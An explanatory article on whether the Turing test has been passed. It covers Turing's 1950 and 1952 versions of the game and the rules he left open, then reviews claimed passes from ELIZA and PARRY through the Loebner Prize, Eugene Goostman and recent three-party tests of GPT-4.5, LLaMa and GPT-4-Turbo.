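# Has the Turing test been passed? Loose and strict versions of the test, and what full indistinguishability would require

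## Turing's imitation game and what he left unspecified

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can pass for a human in typed conversation. A judge exchanges messages with one or more hidden participants, any of whom may be a machine, and then decides who is human. The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 under the name "imitation game". Philosophers have argued ever since about what a pass would prove, and programmers have tried to build a machine that passes.

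Large language models have made this a practical question. These are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce language, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. The model composes each message from a set of written instructions and the conversation so far.

Experimenters who have given such models the test disagree about the outcome. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that models passed a five-minute version. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a different model was tested with no time limit, all but one of the judges identified it as the machine. Both teams started from Turing's own game, and his text allows both designs.

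### The game of 1950

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question of whether machines can think. He argued that settling it by how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think" would make it a matter for an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

Turing first described the game with three people and no machine. A man and a woman sit apart from the judge, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge knows the two hidden participants, or witnesses, only as X and Y, questions them both, and must say at the end which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly, so if the judge asks about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can say that she is the real woman, but the man can say the same.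 Everyone communicates in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that their voices don't give them away.

Turing then asked what would happen when a machine takes the man's part, and whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. On this wording, the first game sets the standard for the second. If judges mistake the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine matches him when judges pick it as the human in 40 games out of 100, even though they catch it in the other 60. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's collected writings, therefore reads the man-woman game as part of the scoring, whereas Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges dismissed it as a red herring.

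Turing wanted the judge to be able to ask about almost any subject. In his specimen dialogue the judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines to write, saying it has no gift for poetry. The judge also sets a small chess problem and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness waits about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. In a second specimen the judge questions the witness about a line of Shakespeare, asking whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", then whether "a winter's day" would, and then whether Mr Pickwick would mind being compared to Christmas, which is a winter's day. Each question builds on the previous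 answer, so this judge tests the witness much more closely than a stranger making small talk would.

The judge cannot see, hear or touch the witnesses. They may boast of their strength or beauty, but the judge cannot demand a demonstration. Turing counted this as an advantage, since it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones.

### The forecast

Later in the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play the game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes).

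Many people have since treated fooling 30% of judges for five minutes as the pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues call that a misreading, and Turing's paper supports them. The figures appear where Turing gives his own beliefs about the future of computing, well after he poses the question the game is meant to answer. That question compares the machine with the man and includes no percentage. A machine could also meet these figures while the average judge identified it correctly 70% of the time, whereas someone guessing between two witnesses would be right half the time.

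*Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020), a doctoral thesis on the history of the test, gives a sensible account of the purpose of Turing's figures. On this reading, Turing chose a simplified form of the game so that he could make a prediction that an experiment could decide. This is consistent with his statement near the end of his paper that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment.

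### The jury of 1952

Two years later, Turing changed the design in the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. A jury replaces the lone judge and questions a single hidden witness, which may be a man or a machine. The jurors "should not be expert about machines", and the machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of them. Turing did not say how large that proportion must be.

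Turing saw a weakness in the new arrangement. Jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might call every witness a machine without thinking. He therefore proposed that each jury judge quite a number of times, and that the witness sometimes be a man.

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts how few limits Turing put on the conversation. The jury may ask anything, and may make statements instead of asking questions. The machine may use all sorts of tricks to seem more human. Newman thought it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed, estimating at least 100 years.

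Some readers have taken this to mean that Turing was postponing his 1950 forecast. Gonçalves objects that the two dates belong to two different tests, which seems right. One date is for a five-minute game in which the judge still does clearly better than chance, and the other is for open-ended questioning in which the machine must convince much of a jury that it is human. So Turing expected the demanding version to take about half a century longer than the easy one.

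### What the rules leave open

Anyone who runs the test has to add rules to it. The table lists what Turing wrote in 1950 and 1952 alongside the decisions he left to others.

| Choice | What Turing wrote | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five minutes, in the forecast only | Whether to set a limit at all |
| Judges | "Average" (1950); not expert about machines (1952) | Practice, motivation, access to tools |
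| Human witness | A woman, later a man | Age, education, skill at writing, background shared with the judge |
| Incentives | The human witness tries to help the judge | Pay, prizes, the cost of a wrong verdict |
| Number of games | Several judges and "statistics" (1950); "quite a number" of verdicts per jury (1952) | Any figure |
| Score | Wrong verdicts "as often" as in the man-woman game (1950); "a considerable proportion" of the jury (1952) | How close is close enough, and how large a proportion counts |

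Gonçalves concludes from gaps like these that Turing must have meant the game as a thought experiment for arguing with people who held that machines could never think, because he put forward one version after another between 1948 and 1952 and showed little interest in fixing the details of any of them. But Turing also remarked that one could use a number of judges and compile statistics on how often they were right. For an experimenter, the two positions are compatible, since Turing thought that someone could run the game but did not write a protocol for it.

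Each gap in the rules affects how hard the test is. Time is the clearest example, since every further exchange gives the judge another chance to catch a mistake. In her entry on the test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Proudfoot points out that Turing never said a game must have a time limit, so judges could go on until they felt sure. She also notes that the choice of human witness makes the machine's task easier or harder, because a child or a poor writer sets a different standard from a fluent adult.

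Scholars disagree even about the sex of the human witness. Turing replaced the man with a machine but did not say that the woman had left the game, so on a literal reading the machine must pass itself off as a woman. Later in the paper, however, a man plays the second witness, and in his 1952 version the machine has to pretend to be a man. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, sides with those who conclude that the witness can be any human being, and experimenters have mostly worked on that assumption.

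The number of games matters because luck in a short series can make a machine that judges usually catch look like one they cannot tell from a person. A machine that judges would pick as the human only 35% of the time in the long run would still win at least half of 20 games about one time in eight. Over 100 games, that would happen less than one time in 500.

It is also unclear what the judge may ask. Proudfoot's encyclopedia entry presents the 1950 test as a discursive conversation that rules out the trick questions computer scientists use to unmask chatbots, such as asking who an ambiguous "he" refers to in a sentence. This seems to conflict with Turing's statement on the radio that the jury may ask anything.

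The two 2025 experiments filled the gaps in Turing's description differently. Jones and Bergen gave their judges five minutes, the figure in Turing's forecast, and recruited psychology undergraduates and paid online participants. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit. Because Turing had said in 1952 that jurors should not be experts, they kept people from computer science and philosophy departments out of the games with the machine. This applied a rule from the jury version of the test to the three-person game of 1950, for which Turing described the judge's ability only as "average".

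### One witness or two

Experimenters also have to decide how many witnesses each judge faces. In a two-party test the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. In a three-party test the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and says which is the human.

Turing's 1950 game is a three-party test, while his 1952 version, judged by a jury, is a two-party one. An earlier version, in a 1948 report quoted by Proudfoot, also has two parties. A weak chess player faces either another weak player or a person who works out a program's moves with pencil and paper, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had tried something like this. In the 1950 paper he also mentioned a form of the game without the second witness, and compared it to an oral examination that shows whether a student has understood something or merely learned it by heart.

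The two designs use different measures. The usual measure in a three-party test is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%. Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is 100% minus the win rate, so Turing's forecast of at most 70% right identifications corresponds to a win rate of at least 30%. The measure in a two-party test is the judged-human rate, the share of conversations after which the judge calls the witness human. Experimenters also need this rate for real people, because a judge who calls everyone human would give any machine a perfect score.

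Jones and Bergen give two reasons why the three-party test is normally harder for the machine. The judge can compare the machine's answers directly with a real person's, whereas a judge with one witness has only a general idea of how people write. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human, and so cannot call every witness human or every witness a machine. Temtsin and colleagues add that people tend to see human qualities in machines. This tendency can inflate the machine's results in a two-party test, and the presence of a real person helps to control it.

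A bored or odd human witness may seem less human than the machine, and a judge with five minutes for two conversations has about two and a half minutes for each.

### Loose and strict tests

Tests also differ in how good a chance they give the judge of identifying the machine. A loose test is short, uses lay judges without special help, and ends with a single verdict. In a strict test, skilled, motivated judges have ample time and tools, and the machine passes only if they still do no better than guessing. Either kind can have one witness or two. Jones and Bergen ran a loose three-party test.

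Turing described neither a purely loose test nor a purely strict one. His forecast assumes a short conversation and an ordinary judge, as in a loose test, but sets an even lower bar, since the judge may be right 70% of the time. The jury he described in 1952 may ask anything, as in a strict test, but its members must not be experts. Temtsin and colleagues ran a test that also falls in between, with unlimited time and lay judges.

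Passing a loose test shows only what a particular group of judges managed to notice in a few minutes. A pass in a strict test would mean that even the best judges had found no usable difference between the machine and a person. A single judge with a reliable method of telling them apart is enough to refute that claim, however many lay judges the machine has fooled.

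## Claims of a pass from ELIZA to GPT-4, 1966 to 2024

The best-known claims of a pass before 2025 all rested on loose tests, and the earliest rested on no formal test. Programmers moved from short lists of pattern-matching rules to large language models, but the weaknesses in the claims changed much less. For instance, organisers restricted what judges could ask, or a programmer gave the machine a character whose odd replies a judge would excuse.

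### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published ELIZA in 1966, which many people regard as the first chatbot. Its best-known set of rules made it reply roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who keeps patients talking by turning their remarks back to them.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how the program produces replies without any grasp of the subject. The program scans the user's input from left to right for keywords, some of which outrank others. After finding one, it discards everything after the next comma or full stop, so it works on only one phrase or sentence at a time. Each keyword has templates for splitting a sentence into parts, and each template has patterns for building a reply from those parts. ELIZA tries the templates in turn until one fits.

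If a user types "Yesterday you laughed at me", ELIZA finds the keyword "you" and applies a template that fits any sentence that contains "you" and ends in "me". Weizenbaum wrote this template as (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. ELIZA splits the sentence into "yesterday", "you", "laughed at" and "me", keeps only the third part, and puts it inside a stock phrase to get "What makes you think I laughed at you". If the user then types "I am the youngest of three", a template for "I am" adds whatever follows to "How long have you been", so ELIZA replies "How long have you been the youngest of three". The first reply sounds attentive and the second absurd, but ELIZA produces both the same way because its rules don't depend on what the words mean.

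If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a remark that would suit any conversation or returns to something the user typed earlier. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the user's boyfriend, who was mentioned near the start. The program produces this question because "Bullies" contains no keyword, though the question looks like a therapist's insight.

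Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that speakers make this assumption themselves, and that they also supply all the knowledge and insight they credit to the listener.

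The claim that ELIZA did well at Turing's game goes back to Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on the program. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), a history of ELIZA, quotes Weizenbaum's remark that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, which he called "a striking form of Turing's test". He did not say how many subjects there were, and he had no human witness for comparison and no count of verdicts. To make the test more rigorous, he suggested letting subjects believe that a person in another room was typing the replies, then making the program steadily worse to see when they stopped believing it.

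According to Shrager, Weizenbaum never ran such experiments, although he had built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret what a machine tells them. He showed the same interest in a 1962 article about a program for the board game gomoku, where he suggested, with some sarcasm, measuring the success of an "artificially intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of observers it fools by the time they take to catch on. Few people who later claimed a pass took that time into account.

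The ELIZA effect is people's readiness to credit even very simple programs with human qualities. It means a machine may score well on a Turing test only because the judges are credulous. One remedy is to have the same judges test ELIZA and compare the scores.

ELIZA's original code was lost for more than fifty years. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team found it in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running on a restored version of MIT's time-sharing system. With the 1966 script, the program reproduced the published conversation except in two places, so it is close to what ELIZA printed at the time.

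### PARRY

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford who had worked with Weizenbaum, wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. It checked each sentence from the interviewer for signs of hostility or goodwill and adjusted three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. For example, "You are mentally ill" would raise anger, and a question about the Mafia would raise fear. PARRY then used the topic and the three numbers to pick a reply from lists of ready-made sentences. A "strong" version also simulated a delusion about the Mafia.

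Colby's group tested the program twice. In the first test, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971, *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*) had eight psychiatrists interview real patients and the program by teletype. They also sent transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, of whom 33 replied. The judges rated how paranoid each patient seemed on a scale from 0 to 9, and nobody told them that some of the interviews were with a program. In 41 comparisons, judges rated the program more paranoid 15 times and the real patient 20 times, with 6 ties.

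The experiment established that PARRY seemed paranoid, but not that it seemed human, because no judge had to consider whether it was. Colby's group deliberately did not tell the judges that a program was involved. The group had found that judges who know about a program ask questions designed to expose it, instead of questions relevant to paranoia. In Turing's test, however, the judge's job is to expose the machine.

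One interview shows how the diagnosis helped PARRY. A psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that the reply did not follow from the question, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

The second test came closer to Turing's game. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer program, and asked which. Of the 41 who answered, 21 were right (51%). To address the possible objection that psychiatrists knew too little about computers, the researchers sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists. Of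 the 67 who answered, 32 were right (48%). Colby and Hilf concluded that expert judges could not distinguish the program from a patient.

Their judges, however, only read transcripts and could not ask questions. The psychiatrists who had conducted the interviews did not know that a program was taking part, so they had no reason to ask revealing questions. With only 41 verdicts, the margin of error for the psychiatrists runs from about 36% to 66%, so psychiatrists in general could still be right nearly two times in three. The evidence is weaker still because all the verdicts concerned transcripts from the same eight interviewers. Colby and Hilf conceded that the program would fail a stricter test in which experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

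The choice of a paranoid patient was also a difficulty because people expect irrelevant answers from such a character. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, called the trick of giving a program this kind of character "PARRY's finesse". His paper *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) recounts that Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing a model of an autistic child that responded exactly as such a patient would, "that is, not at all", and could therefore run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

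### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 the test became a public contest. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, put up a prize for the most human-like program. A committee that included Weizenbaum and was led by the philosopher Daniel Dennett planned the first event, held on 8 November at Boston's Computer Museum. Shieber was a referee.

The committee thought that no program had any chance in Turing's unrestricted game, so it gave each witness a single topic and required the judges to keep to it and to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement, and the committee made sure that none had special expertise in computer science. They were to question six programs and four people, but some of the rented computers failed, so only two of the people took part and each conversation was cut from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

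Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs. The best program, by Joseph Weintraub, offered "whimsical conversation" as its topic, and five of the ten judges thought it was human. Across all six programs, the judges mistook a program for a person in 8 of 60 verdicts. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a machine. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

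Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test. Dennett, on behalf of the committee, threatened to sue, and Weintraub apparently dropped the claim.

The program owed much of its score to its topic. Shieber points out that whimsy is a style of conversation and hardly a topic, so the program could talk nonsense and still do what it had promised. PARRY's simulated paranoia had excused its odd replies in a similar way. The ban on trickery also protected the program. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would show that his own program was a machine. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. The rules allowed neither.

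The scoring may also have added errors. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human. After the equipment failure exactly two were, so any judge who classed Clay as a machine also had to class a program as human. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could explain at most two of the mistakes.

Shieber thought the Loebner contest misguided and compared it to an annual prize for human-powered flight founded in Leonardo da Vinci's time. In his analogy, the first winner has springs on his shoes, and everyone else then builds bigger springs because a year is too short to invent the wing. According to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016), Loebner defended the contest as a way to measure the state of the art. Both had a point, since the contest did measure how well programs of the day could fool lay judges, but the winning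 methods were largely those of ELIZA.

The rules changed often after that. From 1995 judges could talk about anything. In 2003 they had five minutes with each witness, and from 2004 to 2007 they had more than twenty minutes for each pair of one person and one program. In 2008 and 2009 they had five minutes for both conversations at once, and from 2010 they had twenty-five. Scores from different years are therefore hard to compare. The 2008 winner, Elbot, fooled 3 of 12 judges (25%), but each judge had an average of two and a half minutes to question it.

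The writer Brian Christian, who took part as a hidden human in 2009, describes the contest in Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?*. He filled his replies with personal details, and no judge took him for a machine. He explains that chatbots of the time assembled their answers from fragments of stored conversations, so each answer might make sense but be inconsistent with the others. One chatbot told him both that it was "happily married" and that it was "still looking for love". People who are not looking for a machine may overlook such slips for a long time. Epstein, who helped found the contest, was fooled for four months by a chatbot he met online.

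Loebner offered $25,000 for a program that judges could not tell from a person in text, and $100,000 for one that could also handle images and sound. Nobody won either prize. In September 2019 the organisers dropped the Turing test format, and members of the public chatted with seventeen bots they knew were bots. That contest was the last. The prize was defunct by 2020, which is probably why sources disagree about the year it ended.

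### Eugene Goostman

Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading ran a rival series of contests, and in 2014 he announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. Three programmers had begun developing the program, Eugene Goostman, in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa, in Ukraine. One of the programmers, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of that age knows some things but cannot know everything. Judges could attribute bad grammar or gaps in general knowledge to his youth, or to English being a foreign language.

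Goostman first came close in June 2012, when it convinced 29% of the judges at a Bletchley Park contest that it was human after five-minute conversations. The contest had thirty judges, five programs and twenty-five hidden humans. At the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, it convinced 33% of thirty judges. Each judge there talked to a program and a person at the same time, once for each of five programs.

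Warwick based his announcement on a common misreading of Turing's forecast, in which fooling 30% of judges counts as a pass. Even by that standard, Goostman was not the first to pass. Weintraub's program had fooled half of its judges in 1991, and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot had been judged human in 59.3% of 1,334 votes at the Techniche festival in 2011, though most of the voters were audience members.

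The announced pass of 2014 differed from the near miss of 2012 by about one judge in thirty. With so few judges, a score of 33% is compatible with a long-run rate from about 19% to 51%.

A judge who knew what to ask could expose the program quickly. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said it could not choose right now. It said a camel had "something between 2 and 4" legs, and gave the same answer for an ant. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the program's wit might fool an untrained judge, but that anyone who understood how such programs work would soon notice the constant deflection. The third of the judges at the Royal Society who were fooled evidently did not ask such questions or did not hold the answers against the program.

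### "Human or Not?"

Language models were tested with far more judges than earlier programs. In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released an online game in which players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. The bots ran on several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month and made over 10 million guesses.

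The company gave each bot a persona prompt, written instructions that tell a model which character to play. One described Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who makes many mistakes in English, is bad at maths and refuses to answer factual questions. Like Goostman's age and nationality, these traits gave the bot an excuse for its weaknesses. The bots could also draw on local news and weather, and they delayed their replies to imitate a person typing.

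Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, 60% when it was a bot and 73% when it was a person. They therefore judged bots to be human 40% of the time and people to be human 73% of the time. Jannai and colleagues did not claim a pass, but they noted that 68% is just under the 70% in Turing's forecast and saw the forecast as partly borne out.

The comparison is loose. The 68% includes correct guesses about real people, so it depends on how often the game paired players with bots. Players also had two minutes rather than the five Turing had in mind. They took turns writing, had 20 seconds for each message of up to 100 characters, and usually sent four or five messages each.

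The players did not always behave as judges or witnesses should. Each player judged while also trying to seem human to the partner, or sometimes trying not to. Many imitated a bot for fun, and "As an AI language model" became one of the most common phrases in messages written by people. Partners still recognised 75.3% of these imitators as human. Players could also play as often as they liked, and nothing depended on the result.

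The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline. A simple program like ELIZA might also have deceived many of these players in two minutes, in which case the 40% would reflect hurried judges more than capable bots. Later evidence gives this some support. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, gave GPT-4 one of the prompts AI21 Labs had published and ran it in a five-minute test with a separate role for the judge. Judges called it human in only 21% of 43 games, about as often as they did ELIZA.

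### The two-party tests of GPT-4

That comparison came from a public web test that Jones and Bergen (2023) describe in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*. They built 45 machine witnesses from GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, varying the persona prompt and how randomly the model chose its words. ELIZA and human witnesses served as baselines. Nearly 2,000 people recruited through social media took part, and each judge had up to five minutes with one witness.

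The researchers analysed 4,730 games. They excluded more than 2,000 others in which the judge had just met three machines in a row. This happened when few other people were online, and it led judges to expect a machine. The software steered new games towards the witnesses that were doing best. GPT-4's score depended on its prompt, and it passed for human in 49.7% of 855 games with the best one and 6% of 18 games with the worst. Real people did so in 66% of games, ELIZA in 22% and the best GPT-3.5 witness in 20%.

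ELIZA's lead over GPT-3.5 is surprising for a program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen suggest it benefited from lacking the habits people associate with language models, such as wordiness and eagerness to help. Some judges also thought it was too bad to be a modern AI and concluded that it must be a person being difficult.

Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous. They had tried many prompts without fixing in advance what would count as success, the judges were volunteers with nothing at stake, and some human witnesses had pretended to be machines for fun.

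Jones and Bergen's next study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), was more controlled. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group served as human witnesses, and each judge in the other four questioned a single witness for five minutes. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

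Jones and Bergen had preregistered a rule that a model would pass if judges did no better than chance at detecting it but could still detect ELIZA. The second condition guards against a pass by default, since judges who guess would also score 50%, as might judges questioning a silent witness. GPT-4 met both conditions, and Jones and Bergen called this the first robust demonstration that any artificial system passes an interactive two-party test.

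The sample was modest, at roughly 100 games per kind of witness, and GPT-4's true pass rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 44% to 63%. Jones and Bergen had predicted that GPT-4 would do better than GPT-3.5, but found no reliable difference. In their 2023 study, GPT-3.5 scored only 14% with GPT-4's best prompt, though over just 28 games. The judges do not seem to have become more lenient between the two studies, because ELIZA and the human witnesses scored almost the same in both. GPT-3.5's improvement probably came more from a revised prompt and a newer version of the model.

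The following year, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) published the work in a conference volume under the same title, adding a second experiment in which undergraduates judged GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model given the same prompt. The students called it human 77% of the time, compared with 71% for real people. The researchers nevertheless described their results more cautiously than before, as demonstrating a pass "on some interpretations".

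### What 54% means when real people score 67%

The judges called a third of the real people machines, so a judged-human rate of 54% is best compared with about 67% rather than 100%. Jones and Bergen expect the rate for real people to fall as machines improve. Judges recognise people easily when programs are poor, but begin to doubt fluent people once they know that a program can write fluently.

If judges questioned 100 people and 100 copies of GPT-4 and gave verdicts at the rates in the 2024 study, they would call 67 of the people and 54 of the copies human. Only 55% of those 121 witnesses would be people. The judges would be right about 67 people and 46 copies, or 113 of the 200 witnesses. That is an accuracy of about 57%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

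The same calculation puts the other results on a common scale. The last column gives the accuracy, rounded to a whole number, that judges would have if half of the witnesses were people.

| Experiment | Machine | Machine judged human | People judged human | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, 2023 | All bots | 40% | 73% | 67% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 50% | 66% | 58% |
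| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | ELIZA | 22% | 66% | 72% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 57% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 59% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 73% |
| Jones and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | 47% |

The rate at which judges call a machine human means little without the same rate for real people. If judges called a machine human 50% of the time and real people human 95% of the time, they would be right in nearly three cases out of four. If both rates were 50%, they would be unable to tell the two apart. In the 2024 study, judges called people human 13 points more often than GPT-4. The difference was statistically significant, so the judges as a group could still tell the two apart to some extent. For GPT-4o the gap had closed, at least among those students in five-minute conversations.

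Jones and Bergen suggested it might be unfair to expect a machine to be judged human as often as people are, since the machine has to deceive the judge while a person need only be honest. But a judge who wants to know whom to trust online has no reason to adjust for that difference.

Developers have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones, so the scores in the table don't show what machines can do now. Jones and Bergen also switched to a three-party test for their 2025 experiment with newer models, in which a judge's general tendency to guess "human" or "machine" can no longer affect the score.

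## Tests that put a person and a model side by side

In a three-party test, the machine succeeds only if the judge chooses it over a real person as the human. Researchers published several such tests of language models in 2025 and 2026, and the results look hard to reconcile. Judges in some experiments mostly chose the machine, while judges in others identified it almost every time. The experiments used different models, prompts and judging conditions.

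### Five-minute games

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Jones and Bergen first released the paper in 2025 and published the final version in PNAS in May 2026, adding a replication with longer games.

The researchers ran the five-minute test first with 126 psychology undergraduates at their own university, who earned course credit, and then with 158 paid workers from Prolific. The students' average age was 21 and the workers' was 39. Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as a judge and four as the human witness. The judge had a split screen with one conversation on each side and wrote the first message in both. After at most five minutes, the judge chose the witness who seemed human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. Participants did not learn between rounds whether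 their verdicts were right. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge sent each witness about four.

The judges faced six machine witnesses. One was ELIZA, included to check that the judges could recognise a weak program. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each appeared twice, once with a minimal prompt and once with a persona prompt. The sixth was GPT-4o with the minimal prompt. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. It also gave the rules of the game, recent news and facts that the human participants would know, such as the psychology courses then on offer. The persona prompt added a character, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this character, along with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study.

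Across 1,023 games, the machines had these win rates:

| Machine witness | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, judges picked it as the human over the real person in 185 of 254 games. With the minimal prompt, they picked it in just over a third of games, which was not reliably better than ELIZA.

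The students judged more accurately than the online workers against all six machines, by 6 to 21 percentage points. The difference matters most for LLaMa with the persona, which won 90 of 139 games among the workers but lost 59 of 108 among the students, so the result would have been a comfortable win with only the workers as judges and a narrow loss with only the students.

GPT-4.5's score is also odd because a perfect imitation of a person should win only half its games. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and that a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This seems fair, since the model had a carefully chosen part to play, while its opponent was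 a student or an online worker who improvised and earned nothing extra for convincing the judge.

### Fifteen-minute games

Five minutes may be too short to expose a good imitation, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 new Prolific workers and a limit of fifteen minutes. This time the judges could not stop early. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt.

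In 396 fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 had a win rate of 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. We can't tell from GPT-5's result how the extra ten minutes mattered, because the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa and ELIZA played in both versions, and their win rates were higher in the five-minute games among Prolific workers, at 65% for LLaMa and 27% for ELIZA. Such drops would be expected if longer questioning helped judges, though either drop alone could be chance. However, LLaMa still won slightly more than half its fifteen-minute games, and judges who exchanged more messages in that time were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

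### No time limit, and a man-woman game for comparison

In a test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 36 of 37 judges identified the machine. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and told it to pose as a student at the university.

Each participant took one role in one game. The judge sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each witness, and first practised on a dummy chatbot with a few stock replies. The judge could then question both witnesses without a time limit. The judge gave a verdict by sticking a "HUMAN" note on one laptop and a "COMPUTER" note on the other, then leaving the room. Psychology students received course credit and everyone else received a voucher for 10 New Zealand dollars, whether or not the verdict was right.

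The researchers also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, which few experimenters have attempted. They followed Copeland's view that this game sets the standard the machine has to meet. In 37 games the judges identified the man 16 times (43%), so the men deceived 21 judges. GPT-4-Turbo would have had to deceive about as many to pass, but it deceived one.

Judges identified the man in 43% of the 37 man-woman games, which is not reliably different from 50%, so Temtsin and colleagues suggest that future experimenters could skip this game and compare the machine's results with chance instead. The data support this only weakly, because with so few games the long-run rate at which such judges identify the man could be anywhere from about 29% to 59%. The participants also differed between the two games, since more than half of those in the man-woman game studied computer or data science,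 while the team had barred people from the computer science department from the games with the machine.

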